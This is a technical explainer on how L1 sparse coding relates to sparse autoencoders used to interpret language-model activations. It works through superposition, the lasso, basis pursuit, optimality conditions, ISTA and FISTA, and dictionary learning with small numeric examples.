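# L1 sparse coding and sparse autoencoders: how far their objectives are the same

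## Activations, dictionaries and sparse codes

Sparse coding approximates each vector in a dataset as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The algorithm learns both the dictionary and each vector's list of coefficients, nearly all of which are zero. Olshausen and Field introduced the approach in neuroscience in 1996, for patches of natural images. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network with a similar purpose. Its first half turns a vector into a list of mostly zero coefficients, and its second half rebuilds the vector from that list. In the 2020s researchers began applying sparse autoencoders to the internal activity of language models, hoping to split it into parts that a person can understand. When training includes an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the coefficients, the two methods minimise expressions that look the same.

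### Activation vectors and neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers of units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number for each input. In a layer of n neurons, these numbers form the activation vector x, a point in n-dimensional space. Many layers compute each entry of x by taking a weighted sum of earlier outputs and applying the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues collected 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer of a small language model.

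The simplest way to interpret such a layer is to note which inputs make each neuron fire. This works for some neurons, such as those in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that fire for curves and little else. More often, especially in language models, a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it fires for several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in the 512-neuron layer responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

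### The linear representation hypothesis

If single neurons are the wrong unit, directions may be a better one. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here dⱼ is the direction for concept j and zⱼ measures how strongly the concept is present in the input. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal in a Wimbledon final. Its activation vector would be a sum of directions for tennis, each player, a championship match, an event in England, a decisive victory, and so on. Nearly every other coefficient would be zero, because the headline is unrelated to most concepts, such as cats or algebraic geometry. The coefficients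 may depend on the text in a complicated way; only the step from coefficients to activations is linear. A direction usually has components along many neurons, which is why one neuron can fire for many concepts.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is the claim in the formula above. The second, linear accessibility, is that a linear probe can measure each coefficient. A linear probe is a fixed vector whose dot product with x (multiply entry by entry, then add) gives the coefficient. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (0.6, 0.8). These are not at right angles, so the dot product of x with the cat direction also includes part of the happy coefficient. The probe (1, −0.75) avoids this because its dot product is 1 with the cat direction and 0 with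 the happy direction. If a third concept is added to the same plane, however, a probe for one concept generally can't be at right angles to both of the others.

Evidence for the hypothesis is good but partial. Linear probes work for many concepts, and adding a direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour in the expected way. Counterexamples include features that interact non-linearly or occupy several dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept is best described by a direction, from a weak version, in which only some are. It treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings.

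### Superposition

The activation vectors of a language model typically have thousands of dimensions, and the model seems to need far more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. There are then too few neurons for each feature to have its own, a pigeonhole argument found in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026). The features' directions can't all be at right angles either, because n dimensions have room for only n such directions. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The drawback is interference, which means that an active feature makes features with overlapping directions look slightly active too.

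Interference is tolerable when few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, each representing a feature whose coefficient is never negative. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the dot products of x with the three vectors are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which recovers all three coefficients exactly. If all three features are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel and x is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

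In their smallest example, two on-or-off features share a single dimension. One raises x by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, and each is independently present with probability p. A ReLU decoder makes errors only when both are present, so it does better as the features become rarer. It explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 57 per cent at p = 0.3 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder explains 50 per cent however rare the features are.

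Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small ReLU networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. They said it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

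How many features superposition can fit into a given width depends on how the features are read back. Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active at once. A width n of order k·log(m/k) is enough for exact recovery if the decoder searches for the coefficients with the smallest L1 norm. This is a classical result in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need a width that grows roughly with the square of k. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the width needed for L1 decoding and quadruples the width needed for linear probes. With either method, m can be exponentially large in n.

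Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Two orthogonal features at 45° to the neuron axes make both neurons polysemantic, even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which one on-or-off neuron represents four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next word. The average prediction loss is ¾·ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one feature, but ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two. Training on next-word prediction can therefore favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

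### Dictionaries, codes and the need for a rule

The directions are not known in advance, so an algorithm has to estimate them from the data. The estimates form a matrix D, the dictionary. Each of its m columns is an atom, a direction in activation space that usually has length one. The coefficients for one input form the code z, with one entry per atom, and the product Dz is the reconstruction of x. An atom together with its coefficients across inputs is a candidate feature, which may or may not match anything the network uses. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is overcomplete. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on their 512-neuron layer, up to 256 times as many atoms as dimensions.

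Overcompleteness creates a difficulty that a two-dimensional picture makes plain. Draw three arrows of length one from the origin, the first pointing right, the second up, and the third along the diagonal between them. Let x be the point one step right and one step up. One can reach x by taking the right and up arrows once each, or by following the diagonal arrow alone for about 1.41 steps, or by mixing the two routes:

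| Code z (right, up, diagonal) | Non-zero coefficients (L0) | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | 3 | 1.71 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |

All three codes reconstruct x perfectly, and so do infinitely many others. Weighting the atoms by (1, 1, −1.41) gives zero, so adding any multiple of these weights to a code changes the code without changing the reconstruction. When m atoms span n dimensions, there are m − n independent sets of such weights, or 130,560 for the largest dictionary above. *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) starts from this lack of uniqueness. Because many codes fit equally well, deciding which atoms are "in" an activation vector takes a further rule, and the answer depends on the rule. For example, picking the code in the table with the smallest sum of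 squares selects the one that spreads x over all three atoms.

In sparse coding, codes with fewer non-zero entries are preferred. The L0 norm, ‖z‖₀, counts these entries directly. Finding the code with the smallest L0 is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large dictionary. The count also stays the same when a non-zero coefficient changes slightly, so gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks, cannot use it to determine which way to adjust the coefficient. Different codes can also tie. If x lies one step right and half a step up, any two of the three arrows can produce it, so three different codes have an L0 of 2.

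The usual substitute is the L1 norm, ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute values. It breaks that tie in favour of the right and diagonal arrows, at 1.21 against 1.5 and 1.91. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) explains why L1 yields exact zeros by comparing penalties to forces. An L1 penalty of weight λ pulls each coefficient towards zero with the same force λ, however small the coefficient has become. A squared penalty pulls in proportion to the coefficient's size, so its force fades near zero and never brings the coefficient exactly to zero. For a single coefficient whose best fit without any penalty is β, the L1 solution is zero whenever |β| is at most λ, and otherwise lies λ closer to zero than β. The nonzero coefficients are therefore too small, an effect known as shrinkage. In the picture with x at (1, 1), a λ of 0.1 gives the code (0, 0, 1.31),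 which uses the correct atom but at slightly less than its full 1.41. Raising λ generally produces more zeros, but no formula links λ to the resulting L0, and occasionally a higher λ gives a denser code.

### The two objectives

Sparse coding learns the dictionary and the codes together. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, state the problem as a trade between reconstruction error and L1 norm, with a code of its own for every data vector. A sparse autoencoder obtains its codes differently. Its encoder multiplies x by a weight matrix W, adds a vector of constants b (the bias) and applies the ReLU, which gives z in one pass. Its decoder is the linear map that multiplies z by D, so the decoder's weights are the dictionary. Many versions also subtract a learned offset from x before encoding and add it back after decoding, a detail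 that the formulas omit. With the sum Σ running over all the data, the two problems are:

Sparse coding: minimise Σ ( ½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁ ) over D and every z

L1 autoencoder: minimise Σ ( ½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁ ) over D, W and b, where z = ReLU(Wx + b)

The term ‖x − Dz‖₂² is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and its reconstruction Dz. Both problems need a limit on the length of the atoms, because otherwise doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would cut the penalty in half without changing the reconstruction or making any more coefficients zero. Mairal and colleagues limit the length to at most one, and autoencoders typically fix it at exactly one.

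Papers differ on whether to include the factor of one half. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, leave it out, as do Barez and colleagues. This only changes the scale of λ, so a penalty weight of 0.2 without the half gives the same solutions as 0.1 with it. Software that averages the squared error over the n entries of x, instead of summing it, also rescales λ by a factor of n, so published values of λ that use different conventions must be converted before they can be compared.

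O'Neill and colleagues note that the autoencoder's training objective has the same form as the sparse coding objective. The objectives above differ only in the variables being minimised over. Sparse coding optimises each z separately for its own x, whereas the autoencoder must use one W and one b to produce the codes for all the data. This raises the question of whether a feature learned by an autoencoder trained on a language model can be treated as the solution of a sparse coding problem.

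## L1 sparse coding and its solvers, 1996–2009

Answering that question requires knowing exactly what a sparse coding solution is and how to compute one. Researchers in neuroscience, statistics and signal processing worked out most of this in the mid-1990s, when they arrived at nearly the same minimisation problem for different reasons.

### Natural images

Each simple cell in the primary visual cortex of mammals responds to patterns of a particular orientation and scale in a small region of the visual field. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) tested whether a sparse code for natural images would produce units with these properties. They cut 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They used a filter to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail and remove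 the finest detail. From these patches they learned a dictionary of 192 atoms, each a 16 × 16 image.

Olshausen and Field (1996) minimized the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ·ΣS(zⱼ/σ), where σ² is the variance of the images. They tried |z| (the L1 penalty), log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²) for S, and all three gave qualitatively similar results. Their published dictionary for natural images used log(1 + z²), so the best-known result in sparse coding is not strictly an L1 result.

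The algorithm started from random atoms. For each patch, it held the dictionary fixed and adjusted the coefficients to minimise the cost, stopping when the cost changed by less than 1 per cent. After every 100 patches, it moved the atoms a small step in the direction that reduced the average error. The dictionary settled after about 4,000 such updates, with nearly all the atoms localised, oriented and selective for scale. Principal component analysis, which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, does not give localised atoms on the same kind of data. The atoms roughly matched simple cells, with an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and a length 1.3 times their width, compared with roughly 1.5 octaves and a ratio of 2 for the cells.

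Training also made the coefficients sparser. Their kurtosis, which measures how far a distribution concentrates in a central peak and long tails, rose from 7 with random atoms to 20 with learned ones, at a reconstruction error of 10 per cent of the image variance. Even 7 is well above the kurtosis of a Gaussian, because the penalty produces a peaked distribution with any dictionary. Sparse coefficients alone are therefore no evidence that a dictionary has captured structure in the data. Olshausen and Field obtained better evidence by testing the algorithm on artificial images composed from known atoms, including overlapping ones, which it recovered.

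Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, pointed out that when atoms overlap, the coefficient of one depends on which others are active, so the map from image to code is not linear. In the 1996 procedure for finding the code, each coefficient rises with the dot product of its atom and the image, falls with the overlap between its atom and the other active atoms, and is further reduced by the penalty. When they probed their trained units with single bright pixels, the responses resembled the atoms but were more selective. The input that makes a unit respond is therefore related to, but different from, what the unit contributes to the reconstruction.

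### L1 as a Laplace prior

The penalty has a probabilistic reading, which Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, set out for sparse coding in general. Suppose that every data vector arises as x = Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance s² in each entry. Suppose also that the coefficients are independent draws from a Laplace distribution, whose density (1/2τ)·exp(−|z|/τ) has a sharp peak at zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given x is proportional to the product of the noise density and the Laplace densities. The negative logarithm of that product, multiplied by s², is

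½‖x − Dz‖₂² + (s²/τ)‖z‖₁ + constant

which is the sparse coding objective with λ = s²/τ. Minimising it gives the most probable code. Noisier data call for a larger λ, and so do smaller typical coefficients. Other penalties correspond to other distributions. A squared penalty implies a Gaussian, and log(1 + z²) implies a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than the Laplace.

The most probable code is the peak of the posterior distribution, not its average. The textbook chapter *Regularization* notes that Bayes estimators are typically averages, so the L1 solution is not one in the strict sense. The peak and the average can differ a good deal. For a single atom of length one, with s and τ set to 1 and a dot product of 0.5 between x and the atom, λ is 1 and the most probable coefficient is exactly 0, but the average coefficient is about 0.24. A Laplace variable has no probability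 of being exactly zero, so the zeros in an L1 code come from taking the peak and do not mean that the model assigns a high probability to the feature's absence. Park and Casella (2008) developed the fully Bayesian alternative for regression, which uses the whole distribution.

The Laplace assumption can also fit the data poorly and still give useful atoms. Olshausen and Millman learned an overcomplete image code with a Cauchy prior and found that its coefficients fitted that prior poorly. The coefficients seemed to be in one of two states, either close to zero or at some substantial value.

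### The lasso and basis pursuit

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed an L1 method for regression, where the task is to predict a response from a weighted sum of variables. Ordinary least squares generally gives every variable a non-zero weight. Picking the best subset of variables gives zeros, but a small change in the data can lead to a very different subset. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, is stable but gives no zeros. The lasso minimises the squared error while keeping the sum of the absolute weights below a limit, and each limit corresponds to some penalty weight λ. Finding the code of one data vector x with a fixed dictionary is a lasso problem in which x is the response, the atoms are the variables and the code is the list of weights. Encoding the 8 billion activation vectors of Bricken and colleagues this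 way would therefore require solving 8 billion lasso problems.

Geometry also explains the exact zeros that an L1 penalty's constant pull produces. With two weights, the permitted region |β₁| + |β₂| ≤ t is a square with its corners on the axes, and the best permitted weights often lie at a corner, where one weight is zero.

Tibshirani also measured how often the lasso finds the right variables. In one simulation with 20 observations, three of eight variables had true weights of 3, 1.5 and 2, and the other five had no effect. With the limit set by a standard estimate of prediction error, the lasso chose exactly the right three in 2.5 per cent of runs and included all three in 95.5 per cent. Best-subset selection chose exactly the right three in 24 per cent of runs and included all three in 53.5 per cent. In this small setting, an L1 penalty tuned for accurate prediction rarely missed a real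 variable but usually added spurious ones.

In signal processing, Chen and colleagues proposed two ways to describe a signal with a few waveforms from a large fixed dictionary. Basis pursuit minimises ‖z‖₁ among codes that reproduce the signal exactly. Basis pursuit denoising minimises ½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the sparse coding objective for one data vector with D held fixed.

The main alternative to basis pursuit was matching pursuit, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the atom best correlated with what remains of the signal. On a test signal made of two cosines with nearly equal frequencies, matching pursuit first chose a frequency between the two, and its later steps mostly corrected that error, whereas basis pursuit found both cosines. Chen also constructed a signal from 10 atoms of a 1,024-atom dictionary for which an improved version of matching pursuit selects the other 1,014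 atoms before any of those 10. But basis pursuit was slower, taking 448 seconds for one signal of 1,024 samples on a workstation of the period, compared with 51 for matching pursuit.

### When linear programming applies

A linear program minimises a linear function of its variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. It is common to describe L1 sparse coding as solvable by linear programming, and for the exact-fit version this is correct. The absolute value is not linear, but it disappears once each coefficient is the difference of two non-negative numbers, zⱼ = uⱼ − vⱼ. The problem becomes:

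minimise Σ(uⱼ + vⱼ) subject to Du − Dv = x, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0

If uⱼ and vⱼ were both positive, subtracting the smaller from both would leave the reconstruction unchanged and lower the sum. So at the minimum, at least one of each pair is zero, and the sum equals ‖z‖₁. The conversion doubles the number of variables. Chen and colleagues' largest example, with a signal of 8,192 samples and a dictionary of 106,496 waveforms, gave a linear program with 212,992 variables. If the code has to be non-negative, as in an autoencoder with a ReLU, z does not need to be split.

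Linear programming theory also guarantees a solution with at most n non-zero coefficients, where n is the dimension of x. For a typical x, the number is exactly n. An exact fit is much sparser only when x is a combination of a few atoms. Even a little noise destroys this sparsity, which is one reason to allow some reconstruction error.

Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual is:

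maximise x·y subject to |dⱼ·y| ≤ 1 for every atom dⱼ

The variable y is a vector with as many entries as x. If z reproduces x exactly, then x·y = Σzⱼ(dⱼ·y), which cannot exceed Σ|zⱼ| for any permitted y. Each permitted y therefore gives a lower bound, x·y, on the L1 norm of every exact code. If an exact code's L1 norm equals this bound for some y, that y proves the code is optimal.

A small example illustrates both problems. Let the atoms be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one, let codes be non-negative, and let x be (0.6, 0.8). The codes that reproduce x exactly are (0.6(1 − t), 0.8(1 − t), t) for t between 0 and 1, and their L1 norm is 1.4 − 0.4t. The minimum is 1, at t = 1, where the code uses only atom 3. The code that uses only atoms 1 and 2 has norm 1.4. The vector y = (0.6, 0.8) confirms the minimum, because its dot products with the atoms are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, none above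 the limit of 1, and its dot product with x is also 1, equal to the minimum norm.

With squared error, the same splitting gives the objective ½‖x − Du + Dv‖₂² + λΣ(uⱼ + vⱼ). The constraints are still linear, but the objective contains squares and products of the variables, so this is a quadratic program. Tibshirani classed the lasso this way, and Chen and colleagues did the same for their denoising version, although they solved it with methods adapted from linear programming. The problem becomes linear again if the sum of absolute errors replaces the squared error, or if the error is constrained only by a cap on its largest absolute entry. These changes can alter the solution. In the example with λ = 0.1, atom 3 gets a coefficient of 1 with absolute error and 0.9 with squared error. L1 autoencoders train on squared error, so the quadratic program is the exact problem to compare them with.

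### The optimality conditions

One can recognise a solution of the quadratic program without knowing how anyone found it. Write r = x − Dz for the residual, the part of x that the code leaves unexplained. Increasing zⱼ slightly changes the squared-error term at the rate −dⱼ·r. If zⱼ is positive, the penalty grows at the rate λ, and at a minimum the two rates must cancel, so dⱼ·r = λ. If zⱼ is negative, the same argument gives dⱼ·r = −λ. If zⱼ is zero, a move in either direction adds to the penalty at the rate λ, and neither move helps as long as |dⱼ·r| ≤ λ. In summary:

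- for every active atom, dⱼ·r equals λ times the sign of zⱼ
- for every inactive atom, |dⱼ·r| is at most λ

The objective is convex, so every local minimum is global and any code that satisfies these conditions is a solution. When codes must be non-negative, the conditions become dⱼ·r = λ for active atoms and dⱼ·r ≤ λ for inactive ones.

In the three-atom example with λ = 0.1, the solution is (0, 0, 0.9). The residual is (0.06, 0.08), and its dot products with the atoms are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1. The active atom's dot product equals λ and the others are below it, so the optimality conditions hold. Dividing the residual by λ gives (0.6, 0.8), the same vector used to prove optimality in the linear program. For any λ up to 1 the solution is (0, 0, 1 − λ), and beyond that it is zero. In general, the code is zero once λ reaches the largest absolute dot product between x and an atom.

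The conditions also explain shrinkage. An active atom must remain correlated with the residual at level λ, so an L1 code always leaves in the residual some of the signal that its active atoms could explain. The same shrinkage occurs in autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty.

Chen and colleagues suggest setting λ to σ√(2 log m), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry of x and m is the number of atoms. If x were pure noise, its dot product with each atom would also have standard deviation σ, and the largest of the m dot products would be about σ√(2 log m), so this λ keeps most noise from activating any atom. For a dictionary of 131,072 atoms, it is about 4.9σ. The theory behind this choice covers orthogonal dictionaries, but they used the same value for overcomplete ones.

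If the atoms are orthogonal, the conditions separate into one equation per coefficient. The solution for each coefficient is dⱼ·x, the best fit without a penalty, shifted towards zero by λ and stopping at zero. Statisticians call this soft thresholding. A single matrix multiplication and a threshold therefore solve the L1 problem exactly. For non-negative codes the formula is ReLU(Dᵀx − λ), where Dᵀ is the matrix with the atoms as its rows. An iterative solver is needed only when the atoms overlap.

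### ISTA and FISTA

General-purpose solvers for quadratic programs become slow when the dictionary is large and dense. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, needs only multiplications by D and by Dᵀ. Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, proved that it converges. Starting from any code z, each iteration does the following:

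1. Compute the residual r = x − Dz.
2. Compute the dot product of the residual with every atom, Dᵀr.
3. Add η times these dot products to z, where η is the step size.
4. Move every coefficient towards zero by ηλ, and set those that would cross zero to zero.

Steps 1 to 3 are ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, and step 4 handles the penalty. The method works because each iteration replaces the squared error with a simpler function that never falls below it and equals it at the current code. The coefficients do not interact in that function, so minimising it together with the penalty means soft thresholding each coefficient separately. The replacement is valid when η is at most 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD and measures how strongly the atoms overlap. No iteration then raises the objective. When an iteration leaves a positive coefficient unchanged, steps 3 and 4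 must cancel, so η·dⱼ·r = ηλ, which is the optimality condition for an active atom. Daubechies and colleagues omit the factor of one half from the objective, so their threshold is half their penalty weight.

For the three atoms above, L is 2 and the step size is ½. From a code of zero, the residual is x itself and its dot products with the atoms are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. These numbers are not usable as a code, since they would reconstruct (1.2, 1.6), twice the input. Halving them and subtracting 0.05 gives (0.25, 0.35, 0.45). Further iterations with λ = 0.1 proceed as follows:

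| Iteration | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.450 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.460 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 0.188 | 0.284 | 0.540 | 0.109 |
| 40 | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.840 | 0.097 |
| 42 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.860 | 0.096 |
| 46 | 0 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.095 |
| Exact solution | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.095 |

The first iteration achieves 96 per cent of the possible reduction in the objective, but it leaves all three atoms active when only one belongs in the solution. Removing atom 1 takes another 41 iterations, and removing atom 2 takes another 45. Removal is slow because the atoms overlap. Lowering the coefficients of atoms 1 and 2 by 0.6 and 0.8 while raising that of atom 3 by 1 leaves the reconstruction, and so the squared error, unchanged. Only the penalty favours this exchange, and it changes atom 1's coefficient by just 0.006 per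 iteration. That change is proportional to λ, so removing the atoms takes longer with a weaker penalty.

Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, addressed the slowness with a method known as FISTA. It applies the same four steps, but to a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the latest change:

y = z⁽ᵗ⁾ + βₜ(z⁽ᵗ⁾ − z⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

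One ISTA iteration from y gives the next code z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾. The factor βₜ follows a fixed schedule that starts 0, 0.28, 0.43, 0.53 and approaches 1. Successive small steps in the same direction therefore become larger, and each iteration needs one extra vector addition. In the three-atom example, FISTA removes atom 1 at iteration 16 and atom 2 at iteration 17. The coefficient of atom 3 then overshoots to about 0.93 before settling at 0.9.

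FISTA also has the stronger guarantee. After t iterations from a starting code z⁽⁰⁾, the objective exceeds its minimum by at most L‖z⁽⁰⁾ − z*‖₂²/(2t) with ISTA and 2L‖z⁽⁰⁾ − z*‖₂²/(t + 1)² with FISTA, where z* is a solution. In the example, these bounds guarantee an excess of at most 0.001 after 810 iterations of ISTA or 56 of FISTA. The lecture notes *ORF523* (2013) attribute the fast rate to the form of the objective, a smooth part plus a simple part with corners. Methods that treat the whole sum as an arbitrary function with corners are much slower.

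Both bounds concern the value of the objective, and the table shows why that may not be enough for someone who wants to know which atoms are active. *On the Convergence of the Iterates of the "Fast Iterative Shrinkage/Thresholding Algorithm"* (Chambolle and Dossal, 2015) treats the convergence of the codes as a separate question. An ISTA iteration also has the form of a neural network layer, a linear map followed by a simple non-linearity. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) interprets modern deep networks as optimisation algorithms unrolled into layers in this way.

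### When L1 finds the sparsest code

The exact solution to the L1 problem is not guaranteed to have the fewest non-zero coefficients in general, but it is when all atoms have length one and the input x is one of them. Any other exact code for x must combine atoms that point in different directions. By the triangle inequality, its absolute coefficients add up to more than 1, which is the total when x is coded by its own atom alone. This is why the L1 solution in the example uses only atom 3.

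The guarantee can fail when two atoms produce the input. Let x be (1, 1), produced by atoms 1 and 2 with coefficients of 1 each. The code (1, 1, 0) has an L1 norm of 2, but (0.25, 0, 1.25) reproduces the same x with a norm of 1.5. L1 minimisation therefore returns the second code, which omits atom 2 and relies mainly on atom 3, which was not used to produce x. Counting non-zero coefficients would not identify the original code either, because both codes have two.

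Compressed sensing, developed from about 2004 by Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho, gives conditions that rule out such failures. The best known is the restricted isometry property. For a number k, let δₖ be the smallest number such that every code z with at most k non-zero coefficients satisfies

(1 − δₖ)‖z‖₂² ≤ ‖Dz‖₂² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖z‖₂²

A small δₖ means that any k atoms are nearly at right angles to one another. Recovering codes with k non-zeros depends on δ₂ₖ, because the difference between two such codes can have 2k non-zeros. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no two such codes produce the same x. L1 minimisation requires a stronger condition to find the right one. Candès proved in 2008 that δ₂ₖ below about 0.41 is enough for exact recovery of every code with up to k non-zeros. Cai and Zhang later raised the threshold to about 0.71, which is the best possible in general.

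Random dictionaries of sufficient width meet the condition with high probability, which gives the width of order k·log(m/k) for L1 decoding. With 131,072 atoms, 20 of them active, k·log(m/k) is about 176 before multiplying by the constant. Donoho's *Compressed Sensing* (2006) states the result in terms of subspaces: "most" subspaces are close to the best possible, and basis pursuit recovers the signal from them near-optimally.

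A dictionary learned from data is not random, and no known efficient method computes δ₂ₖ for a large one. But checking the dot products between atoms can rule the guarantee out. For atoms of length one, δ₂ is the largest absolute dot product between any two atoms, and δ₂ₖ is at least that large, so one pair with a dot product above 0.71 is enough to lose the guarantee for the whole dictionary. Atoms 2 and 3 in the example have a dot product of 0.8, so the guarantee does not cover that dictionary. L1 minimisation may still find the right code for many inputs, as it did for x = (0.6, 0.8).

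### Learning the dictionary

The solvers above take the dictionary D as given. When D and the codes are both unknown, the objective is no longer convex, because it contains their product, but it is convex in either one when the other is held fixed. Most algorithms therefore alternate between solving the L1 problem for the codes and improving the dictionary with those codes held fixed.

Olshausen and Field updated the dictionary by gradient descent. Each update adds a small multiple of Σ r·zᵀ to D, which moves each atom towards the residuals of the inputs that use it, weighted by its coefficients. One can also solve the least-squares problem for the dictionary directly. If the coefficient and dictionary steps are both solved accurately, no round raises the objective. The process can still stop at a dictionary that is not the best one, and a different random start may lead to a different dictionary.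 Whether the data determine a unique dictionary is a separate question.

The dictionary step also has to limit the length of the atoms, because longer atoms allow smaller coefficients and so reduce the penalty. Olshausen traced this problem to the use of the most probable code. Ideally, the dictionary should maximise the probability of the data averaged over all codes, but that integral is intractable, so the algorithm uses only the integrand's peak value. An approximation that keeps some spread in the coefficients includes a term that grows with the squared length of the atoms and so limits them. Using only the peak drops this term, so the algorithm has to impose the limit separately.

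How atom lengths are constrained also affects the penalty. An atom of length 2 needs half the coefficient of a unit-length atom to make the same contribution, so it incurs half the penalty. Fixing every length at one gives all atoms the same effective λ. Olshausen and Field instead adjusted the lengths during training to keep the variance of every coefficient equal, which lets the effective penalty vary between atoms.

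K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, alternates in the same way but replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on the number of non-zero coefficients. It usually finds the codes by matching pursuit, then updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the inputs that use it, subtracts the contributions of all other atoms, and finds the direction and coefficients that best reproduce what is left. A singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, gives both at once, with the new atom already at length one. Because K-SVD has no L1 penalty, it does not shrink the coefficients, but finding the codes is no longer a convex problem.

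Both approaches require a lot of computation on very large datasets if every dictionary update requires new codes for all the data. The online algorithm of Mairal and colleagues (2009) avoids this by drawing one data vector, or a small batch, at a time. It solves the L1 problem for each new vector and adds the results to two running sums, Σzzᵀ and Σxzᵀ. These sums contain everything needed to solve the least-squares problem for the dictionary, so the algorithm can discard the data and the codes. It then updates the atoms in turn and rescales any that exceed length one. Under stated assumptions, Mairal and colleagues proved convergence to the set of stationary points, where no small change in the dictionary gives a first-order improvement. Dictionaries could now be learned from millions of vectors, but each vector still required solving its own L1 problem.

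## Encoders trained on the sparse coding objective, 2006–2013

The computation needed to solve an L1 problem for every vector was a serious obstacle in image recognition. A recogniser built on sparse codes needs a code for every patch of every image, during and after training. One system from 2008 used codes at 128 × 128 positions in each image, or 16,384 L1 problems per photograph. From 2006, Yann LeCun's group at New York University trained small networks, called encoders, to compute the codes directly. An encoder needs little more than one matrix multiplication per patch. It is also differentiable, so it can be part of a larger network trained by gradient descent.

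### The first encoders

Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, combined an encoder W with a decoder D but kept the code z as a separate variable between them. For each patch x, the code minimised the sum of two squared errors:

½‖z − Wx‖₂² + ½‖x − Dz̄‖₂²

Here z̄ is the result of passing z through a "Sparsifying Logistic", an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1. Its threshold tracks each unit's average past input, so each unit is strongly active for only a few patches. The sparsity came from this function, not from a penalty on the code. The method applied an L1 penalty only to the encoder and decoder weights, to make the filters more localised.

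For each patch, the algorithm took the encoder's output as the initial code z, improved z by gradient descent, and then adjusted the encoder and decoder weights to suit the improved code. After the first few thousand patches, gradient descent took only four steps on average. The algorithm learned 200 atoms from 100,000 patches in under half an hour. The encoder's filters turned out nearly identical to the decoder's atoms, up to scale, although the method did not force them to match. Using such filters to initialise a classifier of handwritten digits reduced its test error from 0.70 to 0.60 per cent.

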